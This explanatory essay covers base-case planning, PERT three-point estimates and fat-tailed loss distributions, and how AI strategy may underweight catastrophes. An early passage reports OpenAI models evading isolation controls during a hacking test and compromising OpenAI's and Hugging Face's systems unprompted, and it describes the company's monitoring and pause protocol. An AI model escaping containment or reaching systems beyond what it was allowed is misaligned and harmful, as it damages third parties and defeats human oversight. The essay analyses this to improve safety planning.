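# Base-case planning, three-point estimates and catastrophic tails in AI strategy

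## What are a base case, a three-point estimate and a catastrophic tail?

Base-case planning means building a plan on a single course of events, usually the one the planner thinks most likely. Companies budget this way, engineers schedule this way, and governments often work from a central forecast with an optimistic and a pessimistic variant beside it. The method takes little effort and works for most purposes, but it deals poorly with rare outcomes that are far worse than the central one. In artificial intelligence (AI), the outcomes that worry researchers include mass deaths, society-wide damage and permanent loss of human control. The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of that kind, though sources draw the line in different places. The question is whether base-case planning leads AI companies, governments and the people who write safety arguments to give catastrophes too little weight.

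An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows the problem on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reduced some safeguards to test how well its models could hack. The models got around the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

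OpenAI already had monitoring in place. That August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because it considered those the riskiest work. The monitoring did not extend to every run in which a model could use tools. So the plan covered danger where the company expected it and left gaps elsewhere, though this doesn't settle whether fuller monitoring would have stopped the intrusion. After the incident, OpenAI paused a broad class of research runs, then reviewed them one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also began rewriting its main safety document. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023,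 when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

### Mode, median, mean and tail

A probability distribution describes the values an uncertain quantity could take and how likely each range of values is. The mode, median and mean each summarize it in a single number. The mode is the most likely value, where the distribution peaks. The median has half the probability on each side. The mean is the average of all the values, weighted by their probabilities. Outcomes fall below the 95th percentile 95% of the time. The tail is the far end of the distribution, which holds the rare, extreme values.

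The mode, median and mean of a bell curve are the same number, so a planner who mixes them up does no harm. They differ when the distribution is skewed, with a long tail of bad outcomes on one side.

Suppose a company's yearly loss from failures of some system, in millions of dollars, follows a lognormal distribution, which tends to arise when many factors multiply together. The logarithm of the loss then follows a bell curve. Let the median loss be 1 and the standard deviation of the logarithm (σ) be 1.5. Moving one standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the loss by about 4.5, so the loss falls between $0.22 million and $4.5 million in roughly two years out of three. With the median at 1, the mode is e^(−σ²), or e^(−2.25), and the mean is e^(σ²/2), or e^(1.125).

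| Measure | Loss ($ million) | Chance of a worse year |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.11 | 93% |
| Median | 1.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 3.1 | 23% |
| 90th percentile | 6.8 | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 11.8 | 5% |
| 99th percentile | 32.8 | 1% |

A planner who looks only at the mode, the peak of the curve, expects to lose about $100,000 in a year, but 93% of years are worse and the average loss is 29 times as large. Losses exceed $10 million in about 6% of years, and those years account for nearly half of the average loss. If years are independent, there is close to an even chance of at least one such year in a decade. The half of years with the smallest losses accounts for about 7% of the average.

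The mode is also a poor forecast here. The chance that a year's loss falls between half and twice the mode is about one in eight. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when governments prepare for AI emergencies, even the most probable scenario is unlikely to arrive as predicted, so planning "cannot simply follow the modal forecast".

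The size of the gap depends on the skew. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a milder lognormal sample with a mode of 0.680, a median of 0.989 and a mean of 1.677, so the mean is about two and a half times the mode. NIST recommends the median for data with extreme values because such values distort the mean. The median is a good guide to a typical year, but a planner who has to pay for all the years needs the mean because it takes the extreme values into account.

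The mean may not be enough either. A company that sets aside 3.1 million is covered in 77% of years, but if a loss of 10 million would bankrupt it, the average over many years is of little use, because the company could fail before good years offset the bad ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies this to AI testing, arguing that average performance does not describe what matters when losses have a long tail. It draws a comparison with nuclear regulators, who require redundancy and several layers of defence, and analyse uncertainty explicitly instead of relying on a point estimate. Some distributions, such as the Pareto, are harder still to plan for because their tails fall away more slowly than the lognormal's.

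### The planner's vocabulary

A base case is the single course of events on which a plan rests, but this definition is less precise than it sounds. *How To Make Your Cost Estimate* (2020), a paper on budgeting for space systems and other advanced technology, says that sponsors used to demand a "point estimate" from their cost estimators without settling what the term meant. A point estimate could be the most likely cost, the cost with a 50% chance of being enough, or the average cost. The paper calls the resulting number nearly useless for decisions. In the lognormal example, these three readings give 0.11, 1.0 and 3.1, so two planners could both report "the base case" in good faith and differ by a factor of 29.

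A three-point estimate gives an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic value for one uncertain quantity. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from the US Congress's audit agency, describes the usual form as a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each element of a programme's cost. Analysts get the numbers from experts, the programme's performance so far, or the history of similar programmes.

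Plans for AI often have three cases too, but these are frequently scenarios rather than estimates. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe, with a different use for its research in each. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours planning across several futures over "banking on a single predicted future", cites these scenarios. The scenarios show what Anthropic would try to do if safety proved very hard, but they do not by themselves show how likely that is.

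Two kinds of document contain much of the planning for severe AI outcomes. One is the frontier safety framework, an AI company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks as usually taking the form of if-then commitments. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which it is now rewriting. When the company determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it began to require monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools.

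A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power use them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" for AI, but acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as in those industries. A framework sets out in advance what a company will do if a model crosses a threshold, while a safety case must persuade a reader that a particular system is safe enough to proceed with. Both can depend on a base case without anyone noticing.

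### Three ways a tail disappears

A severe outcome can drop out of a plan in the arithmetic, in the estimate or in the institution.

Planners can leave out a tail that everybody knew about by adding up the most likely values instead of the means. Suppose an estimator has recorded the full range for each of ten risks like the one above. The ten most likely values add up to about 1.05 million dollars, while the ten means, which take the tails into account, add up to 30.8 million. Scheduling formulas such as PERT, which dates from the late 1950s and turns three-point estimates into a mean and a variance, are partly an attempt to avoid this mistake.

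No formula can account for a bad outcome that the estimator never states. Some estimators miss it because they are enthusiastic about the programme. GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* warns auditors that a programme's advocates tend to underestimate its technical difficulties. Others miss it because of their method. *Dark Speculation* (2025) finds a systematic bias when analysts estimate AI risk only from past events, because the record contains no unprecedented disasters. It proposes that one team write detailed catastrophic scenarios and that insurers or risk analysts estimate their probabilities and losses, with the two groups repeatedly correcting each other. This process can lower risk estimates as well as raise them, because a vivid but implausible scenario may look less serious once somebody has to put a number on it.

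Screening rules can also exclude risks from an assessment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the British government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year. Any such assessment needs a cutoff, but these rules most affect new and poorly understood risks, whose assessed likelihood is least reliable. The choice of scenarios matters too. Of the 15 that the US emergency agency FEMA once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted towards terrorism.

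The last kind of loss happens after the analysis, when an institution names the severe outcome, perhaps even ranks it first, and then does little to prepare for it. Mengesha and colleagues think much AI planning has this problem. They argue that governments make little use of existing threat models and scenarios for advanced AI because nobody has turned them into a list of what a government must be able to do.

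The example of pandemic planning is harder to classify. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had stated a severe outcome and prepared for it. But they had not prepared for a disease that people can spread without having symptoms, such as COVID-19. In effect, they had chosen one disaster from the tail as their base case and planned around it. They took catastrophe seriously, but their plan still failed in the way that base-case plans fail.

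### Four questions for an AI plan

Four questions help to find out where, if anywhere, a given AI plan loses its tail:

1. What central case does the plan assume?
2. Which severe outcomes does it name?
3. Does it give any estimate of how likely and how bad they are?
4. Does it attach an action, a trigger and resources to them?

The monitoring plan that OpenAI published after the Hugging Face incident does only some of these well. In its central case, OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models, so that safeguards grow along with capabilities. OpenAI calls this crucial. It offers no fallback if the defending models lag behind, beyond the general willingness to pause that it had just shown. It names severe outcomes, including unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, but gives no probability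 for any of them and no estimate of the damage.

The plan is specific on the fourth question. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A plan can evidently include a real commitment like this without giving any number for the risk it addresses.

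A missing answer to one of these questions is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the planner gave the outcome too little weight. That judgment needs a benchmark for how much weight is enough. The planner may have considered the outcome and found it negligible, dealt with it in a confidential document, left it to another body with the power to act, or decided that protection was not worth the resources it would take.

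In the lognormal example, losses above 10 million contribute about 1.5 million a year to the average. A planner who cares only about averages should pay up to that much each year for protection that cancels those losses. If the protection costs 1 million a year, leaving it out of the plan underweights the tail. If it costs 2 million, not buying it is defensible, at least for a company that could survive the loss.

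If the median stays at 1 million but the standard deviation of the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1, the chance of a loss above 10 million drops from 6% to 1%, and the protection is worth about 0.16 million, roughly a ninth of what it was. The typical year is the same in both cases, so the planner could learn little from a few years of ordinary experience about which case applies.

The range of plausible outcomes for AI is very wide. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will level off near current capabilities by 2030, and also plausible that it will accelerate dramatically. A critic who calls a plan negligent and a planner who calls it proportionate may agree about the most likely future and disagree only about how far the outcome could depart from it.

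Other benchmarks avoid some of this difficulty. One is the practice of industries that have managed rare disasters for decades, such as nuclear power. Another is the institution's own rule for which risks to include. Britain's likelihood floor implies that the assessment should include any risk that is near enough in time and has a likelihood above 1 in 100,000 per year. Mengesha and colleagues point to forecasts that put some severe AI risks well above that level. If those forecasts can be trusted, the government would be wrong by its own standard to leave such risks out as too unlikely.

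## How do three-point estimates lose the worst outcomes?

The US Navy created PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, for the Polaris submarine missile, to get away from planning on a single set of dates. In early 1958, staff at the office in charge of the missile tracked progress on charts, rating each subsystem as in "good shape" or as having a "minor weakness". A small delay could go unnoticed even if it was about to hold up something important. Engineers on the programme said that the only realistic way to estimate how long research and development would take was to give a range of times.

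The US Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes PERT, a technique developed by a team from the Navy, the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the missile maker Lockheed. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom, Clark and colleagues, 1959) presented it to operations researchers. In *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique*, Roos and den Hertog (2021) describe it as widely used and note that software such as Microsoft Project includes it. People still argue about whether to use it. Smith (2026) wrote *In Defense of PERT-PLUS* in reply to a colleague who had told readers of a project management journal to stop using PERT.

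### The Navy's formulas

A PERT plan is a network of events, such as the delivery of a motor or the end of a test, linked by activities that take time. The Navy thought the full network for its missile might need more than 5,000 events. For every activity an engineer gives an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*, and the planner converts these into two numbers:

- expected time = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6
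- standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6

The planner then adds the expected times along each route through the network. The longest route is the critical path, and its total is the expected length of the project. To get a standard deviation for the whole project, the planner squares the standard deviations along that path, adds the squares and takes the square root. The planner can then use a table of the normal distribution (the bell curve) to find the chance of finishing by any date.

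The divisor of 6 in the standard deviation comes from a rule of thumb that a single-peaked distribution spans about six standard deviations. The team believed that activities overrun their most likely time more often than they finish sooner, so they did not want to use that time as the mean. They assumed that each activity time follows a beta distribution, a curve that lies entirely between two end points, here *a* and *b*, and they put its peak at *m*. Finding the exact mean of that curve requires solving a cubic equation for every activity, so they fitted a straight line to the answers. The line puts the mean a third of the way from *m* to the midpoint between *a* and *b*.

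The formula approximates the mean of the beta curve quite well. If the peak lies a quarter of the way from *a* to *b*, the exact mean lies 32.3% of the way along and the formula gives 33.3%. But the team wrote that they had chosen the curve by intuition because they had no empirical evidence, and they wondered whether to move the mean by a tenth, a quarter or a half instead of a third. Analysts asked about the origin of the distribution so often that Clark explained it in a letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (1962).

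A task with estimates of 2, 4 and 12 months has an expected time of (2 + 16 + 12)/6, or 5 months, and a standard deviation of 10/6, or 1.67 months. Twelve months is therefore 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and under a normal distribution the chance of the task taking longer than that is about 1 in 75,000.

The Navy team meant the bell curve for sums of many activities, where it is easier to justify, but some users applied it to single activities. The US Air Force's *PERT-Time System Description Manual* (1963) works through one activity with estimates of 5, 7 and 15 weeks, each three higher than in the example above. It calculates a mean of 8 weeks and a standard deviation of 1.7, and concludes that the activity has a 99% chance of taking between 2.9 and 13.1 weeks. That range starts well below the optimistic estimate and ends before the pessimistic one, so the calculation practically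 rules out the 15 weeks that the estimator had said was possible.

### What counts as pessimistic

The Navy team admitted that the pessimistic time was not as clear a concept as they would have liked. They first described it as a time that the activity would not exceed, barring "acts of God", meaning events that no reasonable plan would anticipate, such as wrecks and unusual strikes. They also counted a research project's failure as an act of God if all the experts had expected it to succeed, so the estimator should leave that failure out. If the experts disagreed, the estimator should allow enough time for the project to fail and start again.

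Under this rule, the plan includes a failure only if some expert has already doubted the project. That is defensible for a schedule, since planners can't add two years to every activity in case the whole field is mistaken. But it is a bad way to find catastrophes, because nobody has prepared for a disaster that no expert expected. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar weakness before the Hugging Face incident.

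Instructions for estimating the pessimistic time varied. IBM's *PERT ... a dynamic project planning and control method* defined it as a time that the activity should exceed no more than once in a hundred. The US Navy Special Projects Office's *PERT Instruction Manual and Systems and Procedures for the Program Evaluation System* told engineers to give the longest time the activity would take with "significantly worse luck than usual", which an engineer could easily read as the worst time in ten.

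The formulas treat all of these answers as the end of the distribution. Suppose an estimator follows IBM's definition and correctly gives 12 months as the time that the task exceeds once in a hundred occasions. PERT's beta curve for 2, 4 and 12 months ends at 12 and is already very thin before that, so its one-in-a-hundred point is a little over nine months. Even though the estimate was accurate, the formula leaves out every outcome longer than 12 months.

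If the estimator's 12 months was really a 90th percentile, the true chance of exceeding it is 1 in 10, about 7,500 times what the normal table gives. The three numbers also contain no information about how bad those cases could be. If, for example, the true distribution were a lognormal with its peak at 4 months and its 90th percentile at 12, the average would be 6.7 months, and one task in a hundred would take more than 22.

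| For estimates of 2, 4 and 12 months | PERT with a normal curve | Lognormal, 12 months as 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 months | 6.7 months |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Chance of exceeding 12 months | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Time exceeded once in 100 | 8.9 months | 22 months |

When ten of these tasks are done one after another, the errors in the mean add up. PERT gives an expected total of 50 months with a standard deviation of 5.3, but the true average is 67 months. Under PERT, a total that long has a chance of about 1 in 1,750, so a manager who trusted the calculation would mistake an average result for very bad luck.

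### Errors in the shape of the curve

Mathematicians soon criticized the use of the beta distribution. Grubbs (1962), in *Attempts to Validate Certain PERT Statistics or 'Picking on PERT'*, found that the formulas for the mean and variance are valid only under rather restrictive conditions. Only three beta curves make both formulas exact: the symmetric one, and those with a peak about 15% or 85% of the way from *a* to *b*. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, separated three sources of error in a single activity: the choice of the beta curve, the approximate formulas, and imprecision in the time estimates themselves.

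Roos and den Hertog tested how much the choice of curve matters by dropping the beta assumption. They kept each activity's range and mean, allowed any distribution consistent with them, and calculated the worst possible expected duration for a large set of standard test projects. When activity times could vary by up to 15%, the worst case exceeded PERT's answer by less than 1% on average and never by more than 3%. *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* concludes instead that the errors are significant. The two results are compatible because the second analysis compares curves that share only their end points and peak, so their means can differ, and a three-point estimate does not supply the mean.

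This dispute matters little for catastrophes, because both analyses keep every duration inside the stated range and neither tests what happens if that range is too narrow. Replacing the beta distribution with a better bounded curve would still exclude any outcome worse than *b* from the plan.

### Errors that grow with the network

A standard PERT calculation can also underestimate how long a project will take, because it uses only the path expected to take longest and ignores the chance that another path will take longer. Schedulers call this error merge bias. If a project needs ten parallel tasks, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

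The Navy team knew about this problem. Their example was two parallel activities, each with an expected time of a year and a standard deviation of a month. On average the later of the two finishes after about twelve and a half months, but PERT gives twelve. They guessed very roughly that the simplification might make dates a couple of months too early. They accepted this because a proper calculation was beyond a medium-speed computer of the time, and because a single critical path is useful to a manager.

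*Project schedule risk analysis* (Hulett, 2000) shows how large the effect can get in a small project. Its example schedule has three identical paths of five activities each. Adding up the planned durations gives 17 days, and PERT gives 21. Each path has about a 45% chance of finishing within 21 days, so all three finish by then only about 9% of the time. In 5,000 simulations, the project took 24 days on average. At least one run took 17 days, but the chance of that was too small to register.

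Both calculations assume that the paths are independent. PERT also assumes independence when it adds the variances of tasks along a single path, and there the assumption shrinks the tail more. Independent errors tend to cancel, so the estimate looks more certain as the number of tasks grows. If a path has a hundred equal tasks, each with a standard deviation of a third of its mean, PERT gives the total a standard deviation of only 3.3% of its mean.

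Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, argue that real projects don't behave this way, because the same influences affect every task. In their model, the time for each task is an independent random quantity multiplied by a factor *B* shared by the whole project. *B* might represent a weak team, a bad supplier or an estimator who is always too optimistic. Adding more tasks still cancels out the independent variation, but not the variation in *B*.

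Suppose the shared factor *B* has a standard deviation of 20% in the example with a hundred tasks. The standard deviation of the total then rises from 3.3% to about 20%. The chance of an overrun of 30% or more rises from less than one in a billion billion under independence to about 8% with the shared factor (and a lognormal total). Each task's average doesn't change. The planner has only stopped assuming that the tasks go wrong independently.

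Common causes also change the probabilities when parallel paths merge. Suppose ten parallel tasks each have a 10% chance of being late. If they are independent, the chance that all are on time is 35%, and the chance that all are late is one in ten billion. If one cause delays either all ten or none, those chances rise to 90% and one in ten. Dependence can therefore improve the typical result while making the extreme result far more likely. The same is true of a set of safeguards that share a weakness.

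Trietsch and Baker checked PERT against records of real projects, including nine that one organisation had run under the same manager. Using the estimated and actual activity times, they found that eight of the nine would have missed deadlines that PERT gave a 90% chance of meeting. This was mostly because the estimates were too optimistic on average, and less because PERT assumes that activity times are independent.

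In a second set, of five projects, the bigger problem was PERT's assumption that activity times are independent. Two projects came in so far below the expected time that, under PERT, such a result had less than a 1% chance, and one came in equally far above it. PERT's range was too narrow in both directions. These are small samples, and the comparison used total activity time as though the tasks had run in sequence. But the test also favored PERT in one way, because Trietsch and Baker replaced its beta curve with the lognormal, which fitted the records better. They had found no evidence that anyone had validated PERT's statistical method on field data.

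### The numbers that people supply

All of this arithmetic depends on the pessimistic values people give when asked. In the classic experiment, described in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked students, mostly at Harvard Business School, to estimate uncertain quantities such as US egg production. For each quantity, the students gave a low value that they thought had a 1% chance of being too high, and a high value that they thought had a 1% chance of being too low. If they had judged their uncertainty correctly, 2% of the true values would have fallen outside these 98% intervals, but about 43% did. Training with feedback on their results reduced this to around a fifth.

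General knowledge questions are a harsh test because few people have practice at estimating things like egg production. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, used a much more familiar task, asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average. Their estimates averaged 27 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They actually took 56 days on average. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date, and slightly under half by their worst-case date.

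These answers are a three-point estimate, so the PERT formulas apply to them. The group averages give an expected time of 35 days with a standard deviation of 3.5. The actual average was almost six standard deviations above that. No choice of weights in the formula would have produced it, because it was larger than all three inputs.

Jørgensen's *How to identify risky IT projects* summarises studies of software estimates and finds the usual intervals both too narrow and too symmetric. A developer might give low, middle and high estimates of 15, 20 and 25 hours for one activity and 45, 50 and 55 for another, although actual hours typically have a long tail on the high side. A customer's expectations can also sway estimates, even those of experienced professionals. In one experiment, experienced developers estimated the work for a system after hearing what a customer who knew very little about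 it considered reasonable. Those told 50 hours gave an average estimate of 99 hours, those told 1,000 hours averaged 555, and those given no figure averaged 456. None of the developers thought the customer's figure had influenced them much.

Jørgensen also reports a survey that asked developers what they meant by estimates they had just given. Only 27% meant the most likely number of hours, while 37% meant the hours they would need if they met almost no problems, or no major ones. When developers like these fill in a PERT form, the "most likely" value, which gets a weight of four, may be another optimistic estimate.

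More advanced companies use wider, asymmetric intervals, but Jørgensen shows how these can go wrong too. In his example, the minimum is a 10th percentile and the maximum a 90th, which are easier to judge than absolute limits. The company puts them into the standard formulas, gets a total of 154 hours with a standard deviation of about 20, and announces that it is 85% sure the total won't exceed 174 hours. But the formulas calculate the standard deviation by dividing the distance between minimum and maximum by six, and on a bell curve the 10th and 90th percentiles are only about 2.6 standard deviations apart. Dividing by 2.6 raises the standard deviation to about 46 hours and the 85% figure to about 200.

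Three-point estimates leave out some outcomes entirely. A cancelled project has no completion time to estimate, so the pessimistic value, however large, only describes a project that succeeds late. By Jørgensen's count, 10% to 20% of IT projects never finish or bring the client little or no benefit, and he finds that most cost estimates ignore this possibility.

One of the organisations whose records Trietsch and Baker discuss had very little average bias in its estimates, though its results varied a great deal. None of their data sets showed estimates that were too pessimistic on average.

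### Rare events seen and rare events described

People can neglect a rare disaster by estimating too narrow a range of outcomes. They can also give a disaster the wrong weight even when they know its odds, and that error depends on how they learned about it.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave people pairs of gambles. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, so the average losses were close, at 3 and 3.2. Some participants read the odds, while others learned about them by pressing buttons to draw sample outcomes from each gamble, as many times as they wanted, before making a choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

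The people who sampled usually stopped after about 15 draws across both gambles. Anyone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster has a 48% chance of never seeing it. Small samples therefore explain part of the effect without any irrationality. Similarly, if one project in a hundred ends in disaster, an engineer who has worked on twenty projects has an 82% chance of never having seen one, and will probably base the pessimistic value on that experience.

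People who read about a rare event tended to make the opposite error, giving it more weight than its probability justified. This matters for AI because the catastrophes that worry researchers have not happened, so planners know them only from descriptions. A company that has released many models without a disaster is learning from experience and may underrate the danger, while an official who has spent a week reading detailed takeover scenarios may overrate it. The experiment used small stakes and known odds, so it cannot show which error is larger in AI planning, but it is evidence against assuming that all human bias leads people to neglect rare events.

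### What PERT was for, and what can be repaired

Much of this criticism judges PERT by a purpose it never had. The Navy wanted to know which of thousands of activities would delay the missile, early enough to act. Contractors reported every two weeks and re-estimated the critical activities every month, so if a pessimistic value was too low in March, they could raise it in April. The Navy told managers in its instruction manual that a probability of about 0.5 of meeting a scheduled date was good. That standard is sensible when managers can respond to a missed date with a new plan, but it makes no sense for an event after which nobody can replan.

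Scheduling has remedies for several of these faults. Monte Carlo simulation deals with merge bias. A computer draws a random time for every activity from its distribution, finds the longest path, records the finish date, and repeats this thousands of times, so any path can turn out to be the longest. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* calls simulation clearly the most appropriate method for assessing a project's duration, and Trietsch and Baker regard merge bias as a solved problem because of it. Users can also include common causes if they know how strongly the tasks are related. But the computer draws only from the distributions it is given, so if each task's distribution ends at its pessimistic value, no run can include a task time worse than that.

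Better formulas can improve estimates of the mean and variance. The Navy team planned to make the weight of four on the most likely value adjustable in their software, and modified versions of PERT do this. With a weight of one, the 2, 4 and 12 month task has a mean of 6 months instead of 5. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* offers formulas that also need only three points, but ones that people can judge more reliably. For beta distributions, these formulas are several orders of magnitude more accurate than PERT's, provided the inputs are right. One long-established rule of this kind gives the median a weight of 0.63 and the 5th and 95th percentiles 0.185 each. It gives the correct mean of 6.7 months for the lognormal task in the table, but includes no information about outcomes beyond the 95th percentile. The old formulas also have defenders, including Kamburowski (1997),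 who found three new justifications for PERT's mean and variance.

Calibration corrects the input estimates using past results. To simulate a project, Trietsch and Baker used the ratio of actual to estimated time for each activity in the organisation's other projects. This corrects the average optimism and restores the shared factor *B*, since each past project contributes its own value. In the set of nine projects, eight would have met the deadlines that this method gave a 90% chance of meeting. The Navy's team proposed something similar in 1958, comparing actual times with estimates and revising the weights, but Trietsch and Baker say that PERT in practice is still uncalibrated. Reference class forecasting applies the same idea to whole projects. Both methods need a record of similar work, and a record of nine or even ninety projects contains little information about an event that happens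 once in a thousand.

The 1958 report mentions another option, in brackets, as deserving serious consideration. The estimator would give a time that assumes a research project succeeds, and a separate probability that it does, instead of stretching the pessimistic time to cover the chance of failure. That chance would then be a separate number that a manager could question and act on, rather than being averaged into the time estimate. The team left this option out of the method they adopted.

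## What changes when losses have a fat tail?

Calibration works because a longer record brings a planner closer to the true average. For some losses, nobody could ever collect a long enough record. These losses have a fat tail, meaning their probability falls so slowly with size that a few rare events can dominate the average or the total.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest possible loss, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is

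P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

for any *x* above *m*. The exponent α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, so a lower α means a fatter tail. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. In practice, the average of a growing record then never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to pull it up again.

| With *m* = 1 | α = 3 | α = 1.1 |
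|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 1.26 | 1.88 |
| Mean loss | 1.5 | 11 |
| Chance of a loss above 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Average size of losses above 100 | 150 | 1,100 |
| Share of the mean that comes from losses above 100 | 0.01% | 63% |

The medians are close, and the two risks differ mainly in what happens once a loss is large. Under a Pareto law, a loss that has passed a given size has the same chance of reaching twice that size, however large it is. That chance is 12.5% when α is 3 and 47% when α is 1.1.

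### Averages, clean records and best estimates

Suppose a company has recorded a thousand losses, and α is 1.1. Half the time, the largest loss is below about 745. Records whose losses all fall below that level average about 5.3, less than half the true mean of 11, because the rest of the mean comes from larger losses that are too rare to have turned up yet. A quarter of the true mean comes from losses above a million, which make up only about one in four million losses.

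*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) shows that when α is about 1.13, such an average needs around 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats anything with an α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice.

A record without large losses is weak evidence of a thin tail for the same reason. Suppose a company thinks α is equally likely to be 3 or 1.1, and it has had 100 incidents without a loss above 100. That record is almost certain if α is 3, but it also has a 53% chance of occurring if α is 1.1. The company should still give the fat tail a probability of about 35%.

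It could learn much more from the sizes of its ordinary losses. About 17 of the 100 should exceed 5 if α is 1.1, but only about one if α is 3. This is why Taleb and colleagues think statisticians can estimate α even when they can't estimate the mean. But we can infer the risk of disasters from small losses only if both follow the same law, which is doubtful if they have different causes.

A single "best estimate" is even less useful here than in the earlier lognormal example. When α is 1.1, 93% of losses are smaller than the mean, and when α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean to estimate.

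The chance of crossing a threshold is easier to estimate, but it doesn't show how large the losses beyond the threshold would be. A forecaster might correctly put the chance of a loss above 100 at 6 in 1,000, but the planner would still need to know whether such losses average 150 or 1,100. Taleb and colleagues make this objection to forecasting tournaments built on yes-or-no questions. They point out that insurers instead use expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst few per cent of outcomes.

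### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

Nassim Taleb, a statistician and former trader, wrote that paper with colleagues for one side of a debate about COVID-19. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, led the other side. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the organisers asked both men whether forecasting had failed. Both thought it had, but they drew different lessons from that.

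Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, blamed poor data and poor models for forecasts that were much too high. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths in the US state of Georgia within a month of its reopening, but the actual number was 896. They thought false alarms had also done harm, because hospitals kept wards empty for patients who never came and people with heart attacks stayed away. They wanted forecasters to carry on, but to give full probability distributions and revise them as data arrived.

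Taleb and colleagues thought that no model could make a single-number forecast of deaths reliable. They relied on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. If a distribution has a finite mean, the largest event's share of the total shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but in this record it did not.

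An epidemic cannot kill more people than there are, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the death counts so that the world's population lay at infinity. They fitted the tail on that scale and got an α of about 0.6, which implies an infinite mean there. Converting the result back to real deaths raised the average from 4.9 million to 7 million, because it now included disasters that could happen but have not. The estimate of α is shaky because it depends on the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, and its standard error is large enough that the true value could plausibly be above 1.

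Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a lognormal distribution explained the same 72 epidemics equally well. A lognormal always has a finite mean. With Corral's fitted values, the mean is about 25 million deaths, but more than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than were alive in 2020.

Ioannidis and colleagues also objected that the list contains only the most famous outbreaks, since thousands of others may have killed over 1,000 people each without anyone recording them. Taleb and colleagues replied that missing small outbreaks do not affect the tail. Adding the missing outbreaks would lower the estimated chance that any given new outbreak becomes a catastrophe, but it would not change the estimated number of catastrophes per century.

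The two groups disagreed most about what to do. For risks that multiply and threaten survival, Taleb and colleagues want "evidence of no harm" before anyone relaxes, because evidence of harm arrives too late. Ioannidis and colleagues answered that precautions can also kill people, and cited an estimate that prolonged lockdown might cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. They added that there is no single worst case to prepare for, so a planner has to choose between, say, an event with a 0.1% chance and one with a 0.001% chance, and decide how much to sacrifice to guard against it.

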